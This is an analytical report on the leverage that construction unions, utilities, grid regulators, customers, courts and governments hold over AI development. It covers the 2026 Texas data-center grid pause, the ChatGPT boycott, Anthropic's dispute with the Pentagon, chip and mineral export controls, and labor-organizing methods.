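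Their main reason is work. Members of Local 26 worked about 14 million hours a year a decade ago and 28 million in 2025, and the union expects more than 33 million in 2026, according to The Iola Register's *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too* (2026). Nearly half of their current work is at data centers. At the experienced electrician's rate of $62 an hour, half of 33 million hours would come to about $1 billion in wages, though apprentices earn less. In Emerson's terms, the electricians have come to depend heavily on the developers, who also depend on them.

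Local 26 also has contracts that run for years to come, and expects its members to upgrade equipment in finished data centers. Its political coordinator, Don Slaiman, argues that if unions reject data centers, the jobs will move to states with weaker unions. He has an interest in saying so, but developers' readiness to change sites supports his argument.

Some members are less enthusiastic. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine union locals and heard complaints about crowded sites, long hours and apprentices with almost nobody to train them. Two members spoke under pseudonyms because their officers did not want public criticism. The interviews cannot show how common these views are among construction workers.

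Unions in other industries have less to gain from construction. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation in Michigan, which represents more than 22,000 workers, has called for a moratorium on data centers. Its president, Ian Robinson, said most members don't benefit from the building work but "sure as hell pay the cost," according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026).

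Local opposition may give construction unions leverage that, unlike a strike, wouldn't cost members their wages. Developers want union members to speak for them at council meetings, and a union could refuse until it got better training or safer sites. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) similarly argues that public hostility to AI puts these unions in a good position to make demands. But a union that used this leverage to improve its contracts would still want the data centers built.

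### Strikes on site

There seems to have been no major strike at an American data-center construction site in 2026, and there is no clear case of a strike by the technicians who run the buildings. Construction unions often agree not to strike during a project in return for guarantees about pay and hiring. Even if they did strike, they would delay future capacity, but existing servers would keep running.

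Technicians could affect computing that is already in use. Vantage expected Trident to have 30 to 50 permanent employees, or one for every 10 to 17 megawatts, plus contractors for maintenance, electrical work and security. A group this small would find it easier to coordinate than a large workforce would. But if they stopped work, the servers would keep running until equipment failed, and the company might need only a few dozen replacements from its other sites.

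## Can utilities and grid regulators refuse to power AI?

A developer with land and a building permit still needs electricity, and usually only one utility can deliver it to the site. For a large AI data center, the developer may request 500 megawatts, roughly what several hundred thousand homes use. The request also involves a regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand, and a state commission, which regulates what customers pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the rules for interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

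| Step | What happens | Who can say "no" or "not yet" |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer asks for a number of megawatts at a site. | The utility, if the application is incomplete |
| Grid study | Engineers test whether existing lines and plants can supply the site. | The utility or grid operator, which may offer less power or a later date |
| Upgrades | The utility builds lines and substations. | The state commission, where a new line needs its approval |
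| Contract and tariff | The developer accepts a price and puts up money as security. | The state commission, which approves the terms |
| Connection | The site starts to draw power. | The utility or grid operator and, in Texas in 2026, the governor |
| Operation | The site may have to cut its use in an emergency. | The utility or grid operator, under state rules |

### The duty to serve

Most American utilities have a monopoly in their territory. In return, they must serve everyone there on approved terms. A utility can postpone a connection because its lines are full or the developer hasn't paid, but it can't turn a laboratory away because the utility's managers think AI is dangerous.

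Few utility managers would want to refuse. Regulators let utilities earn a return on the money they invest, so a customer that needs new lines is good for profits. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines for data centers, shareholders put up half, and regulators allow them a 10 percent return. The shareholders then earn $50 million a year. American Electric Power told investors early in 2026 that its Texas subsidiary had contracts for 41 gigawatts of new demand, mostly from data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

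Utilities do fear building for a customer that never arrives. In 2023, AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, stopped signing new agreements with data centers around Columbus because its transmission lines could not carry the load. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved stricter terms that require new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 200 megawatts and uses 100 pays for 170.

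AEP Ohio's requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing 17 gigawatts were probably speculative, since a developer can request power in several places and build in only one. The drop is good evidence that advance payment discourages requests, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much computing Ohio lost.

### The Texas pause

Texas runs most of its grid separately from the rest of the country, so FERC has little authority there. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and the state's utility commission to audit every data center in the connection process before any could proceed. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the waiting requests at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand.

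Most of these requests may never become data centers. In April, they totaled 445.8 gigawatts, but developers had submitted no studies to ERCOT for 321 gigawatts of that. Large users already drawing power accounted for 5.9 gigawatts.

ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that month that 17 of these sites had completed every other step, and that their combined demand would reach 6,608 megawatts over five years. The pause therefore held up more future demand than all of Texas's large users were drawing in April.

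Factories, other large users, and data centers below 75 megawatts could still connect. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of between 25 and 75 megawatts waiting to connect, totaling 8,766 megawatts. Data centers already operating were unaffected, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. The commission also let ERCOT keep large projects in the stability studies they must pass before opening in 2027, so the order delayed the last step much more than the earlier ones.

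Abbott was running for reelection against Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had called in July for a ban on new approvals (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that, under ERCOT's timetable, no large data center would get approval to open before the vote on November 3. Abbott lost anyway. Piven's account of elections fits his decision well. He had welcomed the industry, but he depended on voters who had turned against it, so he slowed data center approvals, which no utility in the state had a reason to do.

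In September, Abbott had also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers. The regulator resumed on November 16, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). The regulator's statement covered only environmental permits, though Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* treats the resumption as the end of the whole freeze. The grid audit was still unfinished in early December, and ERCOT planned to complete it by December 10 and present it to the commission on December 17.

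The audit may leave the public knowing little about individual projects. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers on power, water and noise. By December 3, six had indicated they were willing to allow this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

### Cutting off a running data center

Cutting off a running data center would affect AI much sooner than withholding a new connection. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, new users of 75 megawatts or more must accept being cut off in a grid emergency. They must also prove they control their site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.

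This power is strong but narrow, because ERCOT can use it only to protect the grid. Emergencies usually last hours, and a laboratory can save the progress of a training run and resume later, or switch to backup generators.

Elsewhere, the law may not allow even this. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and serves the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and its July 2026 auction for the year starting in mid-2028 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliable supply. PJM proposed that new large users either bring matching generation or lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected the proposal in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

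Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he wanted state regulators to write that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Until they do, PJM cannot cut off a data center before a hospital or a home.

### Federal pressure to connect faster

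FERC has mostly used its authority to speed up connections. In October 2025, the US energy secretary told FERC to consider rules for users above 20 megawatts. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators, including PJM, to show that their rules for large users were adequate or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

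In November PJM proposed to study large users together with new power plants in a single 12-month process that it says should take half as long as the current one. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The six operators' proposals differ on costs, emergency cuts, and whether a project must supply its own power. FERC still leaves retail service and siting to the states, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains, so states keep much of their authority to refuse large users.

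### Who pays for the extra power?

Household bills give regulators, but not utilities, a reason to refuse power to data centers. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centers, including some that were only forecast, added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, or about 63 percent of the total. Utilities pass most of these costs on to customers.

New demand doesn't always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales. A new customer can lower everyone's bills while the grid has spare capacity, but raise them once the grid needs new plants and lines, as PJM's now does.

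To close its shortfall, PJM wants to buy up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity under contracts of up to 15 years, at an average of at most $555 per megawatt per day. Buying all of it at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year (6,831 × 555 × 365). FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it until February 28, 2027, partly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost between local areas, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*.

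Anger over electricity bills has produced demands that the industry can afford to meet. For example, Abbott's directive of June 10, 2026, required data centers to pay for all the electric infrastructure they need, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). In Luders's terms, the concession cost is low and the disruption cost of an indefinite wait is high, so developers have good reason to agree.

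### Ways around a refusal

The most direct alternative to grid power is to generate power on site, usually with gas. Kern reports that the Texas projects actually being built tend to have their own power and a committed customer. Kern's example is a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. In Mississippi, Elon Musk's xAI installed eight converted jet engines.

On-site power is expensive, but it is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. John Ketchum, who runs the power company NextEra, put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt in 2025, triple the figure for 2022. At that price, a one-gigawatt plant would cost about $2.4 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that year that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 to $60 billion, most of it for chips and other computing equipment. The plant would add less than 5 percent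 to that, not counting fuel and spare generators.

The supply of equipment is a tighter limit than money. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and in 2025 some buyers faced waits of five years or more. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but usually burn more fuel for the same power.

A gas plant also needs an air permit, so a developer that avoids the grid operator still needs approval from an environmental regulator. Abbott's September order temporarily blocked this route, but an automated system kept approving new construction permits. In October the regulator had to shut that system down and suspend 17 permits.

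Developers can also build next to an existing power plant. Amazon wants half the output of a Texas nuclear plant, and the commission's staff recommended approval if ERCOT can cut the supply within 30 minutes in an emergency, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. The commission had until December 12 to decide. Such a deal gives the data center power quickly but takes it from other customers. For that reason, an existing plant in PJM can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed to replace it are in service, and the plant has to pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

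Flexible demand may be the cheapest way to get a connection sooner. Grids are built to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, so a data center that cuts its use in those hours needs less new equipment. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, which for one site equals about 22 hours at full power. The estimate covers generating capacity but not every local line, so some sites would still have to wait for upgrades.

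Finally, a developer that is refused power can build elsewhere. This is harder for the industry as a whole when the refusal comes from Texas, because about a quarter of the AI construction planned in the United States is there, according to CNN figures that Bickerton cites.

### Delay, price or location?

So far, the Texas pause has mainly caused delay. If ERCOT resumes approvals right after the December 17 meeting, the 17 finished projects will have waited about four and a half months. Their eventual 6.6 gigawatts equal roughly 6 percent of BloombergNEF's forecast for American data centers in 2035. The delay could matter a lot to a laboratory that had rented one of the 17, but hardly at all to the AI field as a whole.

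A longer refusal could have a larger effect. If Texas connected nothing for a year and no project moved or generated its own power, the country would lose about a quarter of that year's planned growth. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers would move projects and generate their own power. As with local refusals, the largest companies would cope best, because they can afford turbines, deposits and idle chips. Strict grid rules may therefore concentrate computing among fewer companies, raise its price, and push projects toward states with spare power or weaker rules.

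Hinojosa could test how far a state can go in blocking data centers. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections on water, electricity and tax breaks. But she has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Developers have had since November 3 to prepare and are rushing to get permits before she takes office.

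## Could customers or governments withdraw money, chips or permission?

An AI laboratory's customers can leave faster than it can cut its costs. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That is more than half of what Anthropic took in during an average month of the third quarter. Customers have more leverage over a company with these commitments than over one that could cut its spending as sales fell. But Anthropic's cash in June would have covered the SpaceXAI payments for about three years.

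### How easily can customers leave?

An individual subscriber can cancel ChatGPT or Claude in a few minutes. A company that has built Claude into its own software has more work to do. If it buys Claude through Amazon or Google, it can usually switch to another model through the same cloud account, but it then has to test whether the new model handles its tasks as well as the old one.

Many companies would struggle to switch AI vendors suddenly. Zapier, an automation company, polled 500 US executives in 2026, and 47 percent said their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro. Zapier sells software that works with many vendors' models, so it benefits when companies worry about relying on a single vendor. Still, the poll suggests that, in Emerson's terms, many business customers depend on a laboratory more than it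 depends on any one of them.

Anthropic's five largest customers could coordinate a refusal to buy much more easily than millions of subscribers could. In 2025, two unnamed customers each brought in 12 percent of the company's revenue. By 2026 no customer brought in more than 10 percent, but the five largest together still paid roughly $8 billion in nine months. They presumably buy Claude to make money with it, so they have little reason to refuse. If they compete with one another, an agreement not to buy could also break antitrust law.

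### The ChatGPT boycott

Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began asking people to cancel ChatGPT. Its complaints included the use of ChatGPT-style tools in hiring or screening by agencies such as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The campaign gained a much bigger grievance on February 28, when OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government cutting off Anthropic.

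The best public measurements come from Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people use apps. Lee (2026) published its figures for the following days in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| Measure in the United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on February 28, compared with the day before | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Daily app users on February 28, compared with the day before | Down 13% | Up 5% |
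| Website visits on March 1, compared with February 23 | Down 17% | Up 6% |

The number of Americans who uninstalled ChatGPT also rose 295 percent in a day, and from February 28 to March 3 it averaged three times its level over the previous 30 days. These increases sound more dramatic than they were because few people normally uninstall the app. ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily US users than a week earlier, and its worldwide users rose 3 percent on Monday, March 2. The drop in website visits may also be misleading because the comparison is between a Sunday and a Monday, when more people are at work. The figures end on March 3, so they don't show how many people later came back.

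Much of the money seems to have moved to a rival, Claude. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on February 27 and another 25 percent the next day. On March 2, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times larger.

QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges around this time and later more than 1.2 million. If all 700,000 people had canceled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month. Anthropic, by comparison, took in nearly $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter. The real loss was probably smaller, since many people use ChatGPT without paying. When nonpaying users leave, OpenAI loses an audience for advertising but saves the compute they used.

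The boycott was easy to join because customers could switch to Claude or Gemini, but that also meant it could do little to slow AI development. Anthropic also spends its subscribers' money on training new models. A boycott like this can reward one laboratory's policy over another's, but people who want less AI development would have to persuade customers to give up chatbots altogether, which is a much larger sacrifice.

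### Cloud companies as suppliers, sellers and investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could hurt Anthropic far more than any group of subscribers could. They rent it computing capacity and keep a fee when they sell Claude to their own customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that such sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs rose to $3.2 billion in that half-year, from $120 million a year earlier, mostly because of these fees.

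Google, Microsoft and Amazon would lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and owns roughly 9 percent of it. A complete cutoff therefore seems unlikely unless a government orders one.

A partial refusal is easier to imagine. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favor their own models. A cloud company could, for example, recommend its own model to new customers, or keep its next batch of chips for itself when Anthropic's contract allowed. Anthropic would lose sales or future capacity but could still buy from the other two cloud companies. This would not reduce total AI development much, because somebody else would use the chips.

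### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The Pentagon was a small customer of Anthropic by revenue, but it was part of a government that could tell other customers to leave too. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

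In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans but gave up most of the others. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that current AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also points out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

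On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

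Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so his ban, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing capacity and nearly half its sales. The court later called the ban a "secondary boycott," a tactic that American law forbids unions to use.

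The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue if the whole ban stood.

The government still wanted Anthropic's models. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here." *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and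 news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public.

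The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

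This law covers risks from "any person," so the majority did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model after delivery. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, whereas Lin had found the opposite. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

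Some of the majority's evidence looks weak. The majority cited requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. One example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version made for national security agencies, which has fewer restrictions.

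Both rulings remain in force, so the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

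### Who depended on whom?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that may object to lawful orders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that the San Francisco decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The argument supports buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

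Michael's account of the restrictions is also doubtful. He said on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but the court record describes only two uses that Anthropic still refused at the end of the negotiations.

The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. By mid-June, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, at least on paper, but the Pentagon could still seek the same uses from other laboratories that had accepted its terms.

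Anthropic could afford to refuse and lose the Pentagon as a customer because the contract was worth only $200 million over two years, compared with about $35 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026. The threat to drive away its other customers and suppliers was far more dangerous, but a court blocked most of that. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, above the offer price of $83, so the remaining exclusion evidently had not deterred investors.

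A smaller company might have had to give in. If it sold mainly to the military or couldn't pay for months of litigation, it could have failed before any judge ruled. Anthropic's case is therefore better evidence of what a very rich laboratory can refuse than of what laboratories can refuse in general.

### When governments control a chokepoint

Hegseth's order to contractors resembles a strategy that governments use against one another. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can exploit everyone who relies on it. It can collect information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). A leading example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment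 messages. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

Piven's theory also begins with dependence, but it describes power from below. People withdraw their own contributions, and they have to find one another, agree and endure the consequences. A government that controls a chokepoint orders someone else to refuse. ASML would sell more machines to China if it could, but the Dutch government forbids it. The government doesn't need the support of most of ASML's workers, and it can fine or prosecute a company that disobeys. It also loses little of its own income, unlike strikers, who give up their wages.

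AI development has several such hubs. The table compares what governments can do with them.

| Lever | How fast it works | Who can evade it | Cost to the government's own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licenses for chip exports | New shipments stop at once; chips already delivered keep running | Buyers who smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make do with weaker ones | Lost sales, and more demand for foreign chips |
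| Dutch licenses for ASML's machines | Years, unless ASML also stops servicing installed machines | Factories that already have older machines | Lost sales and possible retaliation |
| Taiwan's control of TSMC's exports | At once for finished chips | Few buyers of the most advanced chips | Very high, since chips are central to Taiwan's economy and alliances |
| China's licenses for critical minerals | Weeks or months, once buyers' stocks run down | Buyers who use third countries, or pay for new refineries over several years | Small lost sales at first, and more competitors later |
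| European limits on selling a model | Probably months, after an investigation | Laboratories that give up European sales and keep training | European companies lose a tool their competitors have |
| US orders on models already in service | Days | Foreign users who switch to another country's models | American customers can lose access too |

### Chips, machines and minerals

Companies have worked around American chip controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, that met the new limits. A year later, the United States banned the H800 as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek had legally bought H800s before the ban, and it used them efficiently enough to train its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

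The controls also hurt American companies, which gives them a reason to lobby against the controls. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a license for another of Nvidia's weaker chips, the H20. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. About three months later, the government agreed to allow sales again.

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Chinese factories have made more progress with older ASML machines than many people expected, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China. But printing the small circuits in such chips on older machines takes more steps and usually ruins more chips, so China would find it hard to match TSMC's output this way. The Dutch government is not entirely free to decide what ASML sells, because the machines contain American parts, which gives the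 United States its own legal claim to restrict them.

Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips, but it is also the least free to do so. In September 2025, its government announced a small restriction on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office there, then suspended it within days. Refusing to supply American AI companies would be far riskier, because Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for help in deterring China.

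China's mineral controls brought a quicker response. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It planned to judge exports for advanced chips case by case. Within weeks, China and the United States each agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year, and China also suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States. The quick agreement is good evidence that the threat mattered, though the two countries were also bargaining over tariffs and much else.

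### Permission to sell a model

The European Union's leverage comes from the customers AI companies have there. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the company to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it.

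The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could have reached about $138 million. The maximum will rise steeply in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue, but losing European customers would probably still hurt the company more.

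A European ban on sales would not stop a laboratory from training models. It could release the banned model everywhere else, or keep using it internally to build the next one. It might change the model for everyone if maintaining a separate European version cost too much, but that depends on how much the Commission asks for. Publishing more test results is cheap enough to do worldwide, while a long delay would give the laboratory a reason not to release the model in Europe.

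In June 2026, a US export control led Anthropic to switch off its top models within days. The control worked that quickly because Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls. A government could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

### Does a country that acts alone fall behind?

Supporters of chip controls argue that advanced AI could help a rival's military, plan cyberattacks or strengthen an authoritarian government, and that chips are the easiest input to deny because so few companies make them. Amodei wants strong controls for these reasons. He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This makes his position more believable, but Anthropic also benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

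Critics reply that every refused sale helps a competitor grow. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which then has more money and experience to develop its next chip. This objection is strongest where a substitute is nearly ready, and weaker for ASML's best machines, because China still has no commercial replacement for them after years of restrictions.

Restricting a country's own laboratories, like a strike at a single laboratory, leaves rivals free to carry on. Suppose, with invented figures, that American laboratories are six months ahead of Chinese ones and the US government halts them for a year. A Chinese laboratory then makes the next major advance, only six months later than an American one would have. If chip controls had stretched the lead to 12 months, the same halt would delay the advance by the full year. Controls on a rival can therefore let a government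 restrain its own laboratories with less risk of being overtaken. But this works only if the government uses the extra time for restraint, and it may prefer to use it to get further ahead.

A joint halt would avoid this problem, and the chokepoints could help to enforce one. China would risk losing chips and machines if it broke the agreement, and the United States would risk losing minerals. These threats work only while each side needs what the other could withhold, and both are spending heavily to reduce that dependence.

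## How does unused leverage become a credible threat?

A government can order a company to stop selling chips, but researchers, annotators and chip workers have to persuade one another to stop work. Their threat is credible only if the employer believes that enough of them will carry it out, and people who have never acted together may not know themselves whether enough of them would.

Jane McAlevey, an American union organizer and negotiator, agrees with Piven that ordinary people get power from being able to withdraw their cooperation. According to Portside's *Jane McAlevey’s Vision for the Future of American Labor*, Piven read McAlevey's memoir and urged her to go to graduate school, where she wrote the thesis that became *No Shortcuts* (2016). McAlevey wants organizers to know, before they call a strike, who will take part by name, and she taught a method for finding out.

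### Advocacy, mobilizing and organizing

McAlevey distinguishes three ways of seeking change. In advocacy, lawyers, researchers and pollsters act on other people's behalf. She thinks this can win seat belts in cars but cannot seriously challenge the people at the top. Mobilizing brings out large numbers of people, but often the same committed ones each time, following a plan made by professional staff. Deep organizing means winning over people who have never taken part and do not see themselves as activists, until they form a majority.

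A mobilizer counts the people who came to a rally, but an organizer in a workplace of 500 also counts those who stayed away, because they could keep the workplace running during a strike. McAlevey therefore prefers to organize in what she calls structures, such as a workplace or a church, where the total number of people is known. The people who sign an open letter have selected themselves, so we can infer little about everyone else from the number of signatures.

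Annotators who work from home for several vendors have no such structure. In an interview with The Nation, McAlevey praises Make the Road New York, which organizes immigrants in unstable jobs by neighborhood instead of by employer. Annotators in Nairobi might be able to organize this way too. But McAlevey adds that Make the Road wins partly because established unions help it, and annotators have few allies of that size.

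### How the method works

Organizers first chart the workforce with the workers' help, recording who works where, who can persuade whom, and whom each person knows outside work. McAlevey thinks workers learn about their own power this way, for instance when they notice that their minister sits on a board with their chief executive.

The chart helps identify "organic leaders," the people colleagues already trust and follow. These leaders rarely have a title and are often not the first to contact the union. Organizers talk with each leader alone, mostly listening, and then ask whether they would rather put up with a problem or act on it with others. Organizers also warn people about what management is likely to say, which they call inoculation.

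Organizers then check the chart with structure tests, which are small public actions of rising risk. Rutgers' *How Jane McAlevey Transformed the Labor Movement* gives a sequence from attending a meeting to wearing buttons at work to joining a walkout. Locker's *Book Review* gives the example of a day for everyone to wear a union sticker, which lets organizers compare departments. If a supposed leader cannot get most of her own shift to wear one, the organizers have probably picked the wrong person.

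The actions have to be public because private support carries no risk. Someone who privately tells a pollster that she backs the union may not sign a petition her manager will read. McAlevey wants 75 or 80 percent support before a union election, although a simple majority wins it, because she expects the employer's campaign to frighten some supporters away. She wants 90 percent or more for a strike. These thresholds come from her experience, not from a statistical study.

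### Chicago's teachers

The Chicago Teachers Union, one of McAlevey's cases, faced an unusually high threshold for striking. A 2011 Illinois law required approval from 75 percent of all the union's members, so not voting counted as a "no." The leadership that took over the union in 2010 set up committees to involve members across 615 schools and ran a seven-month campaign over the next contract, according to Labor Notes' *Standing Up to Corporate School Agenda, Chicago Teachers Greenlight Strike*.

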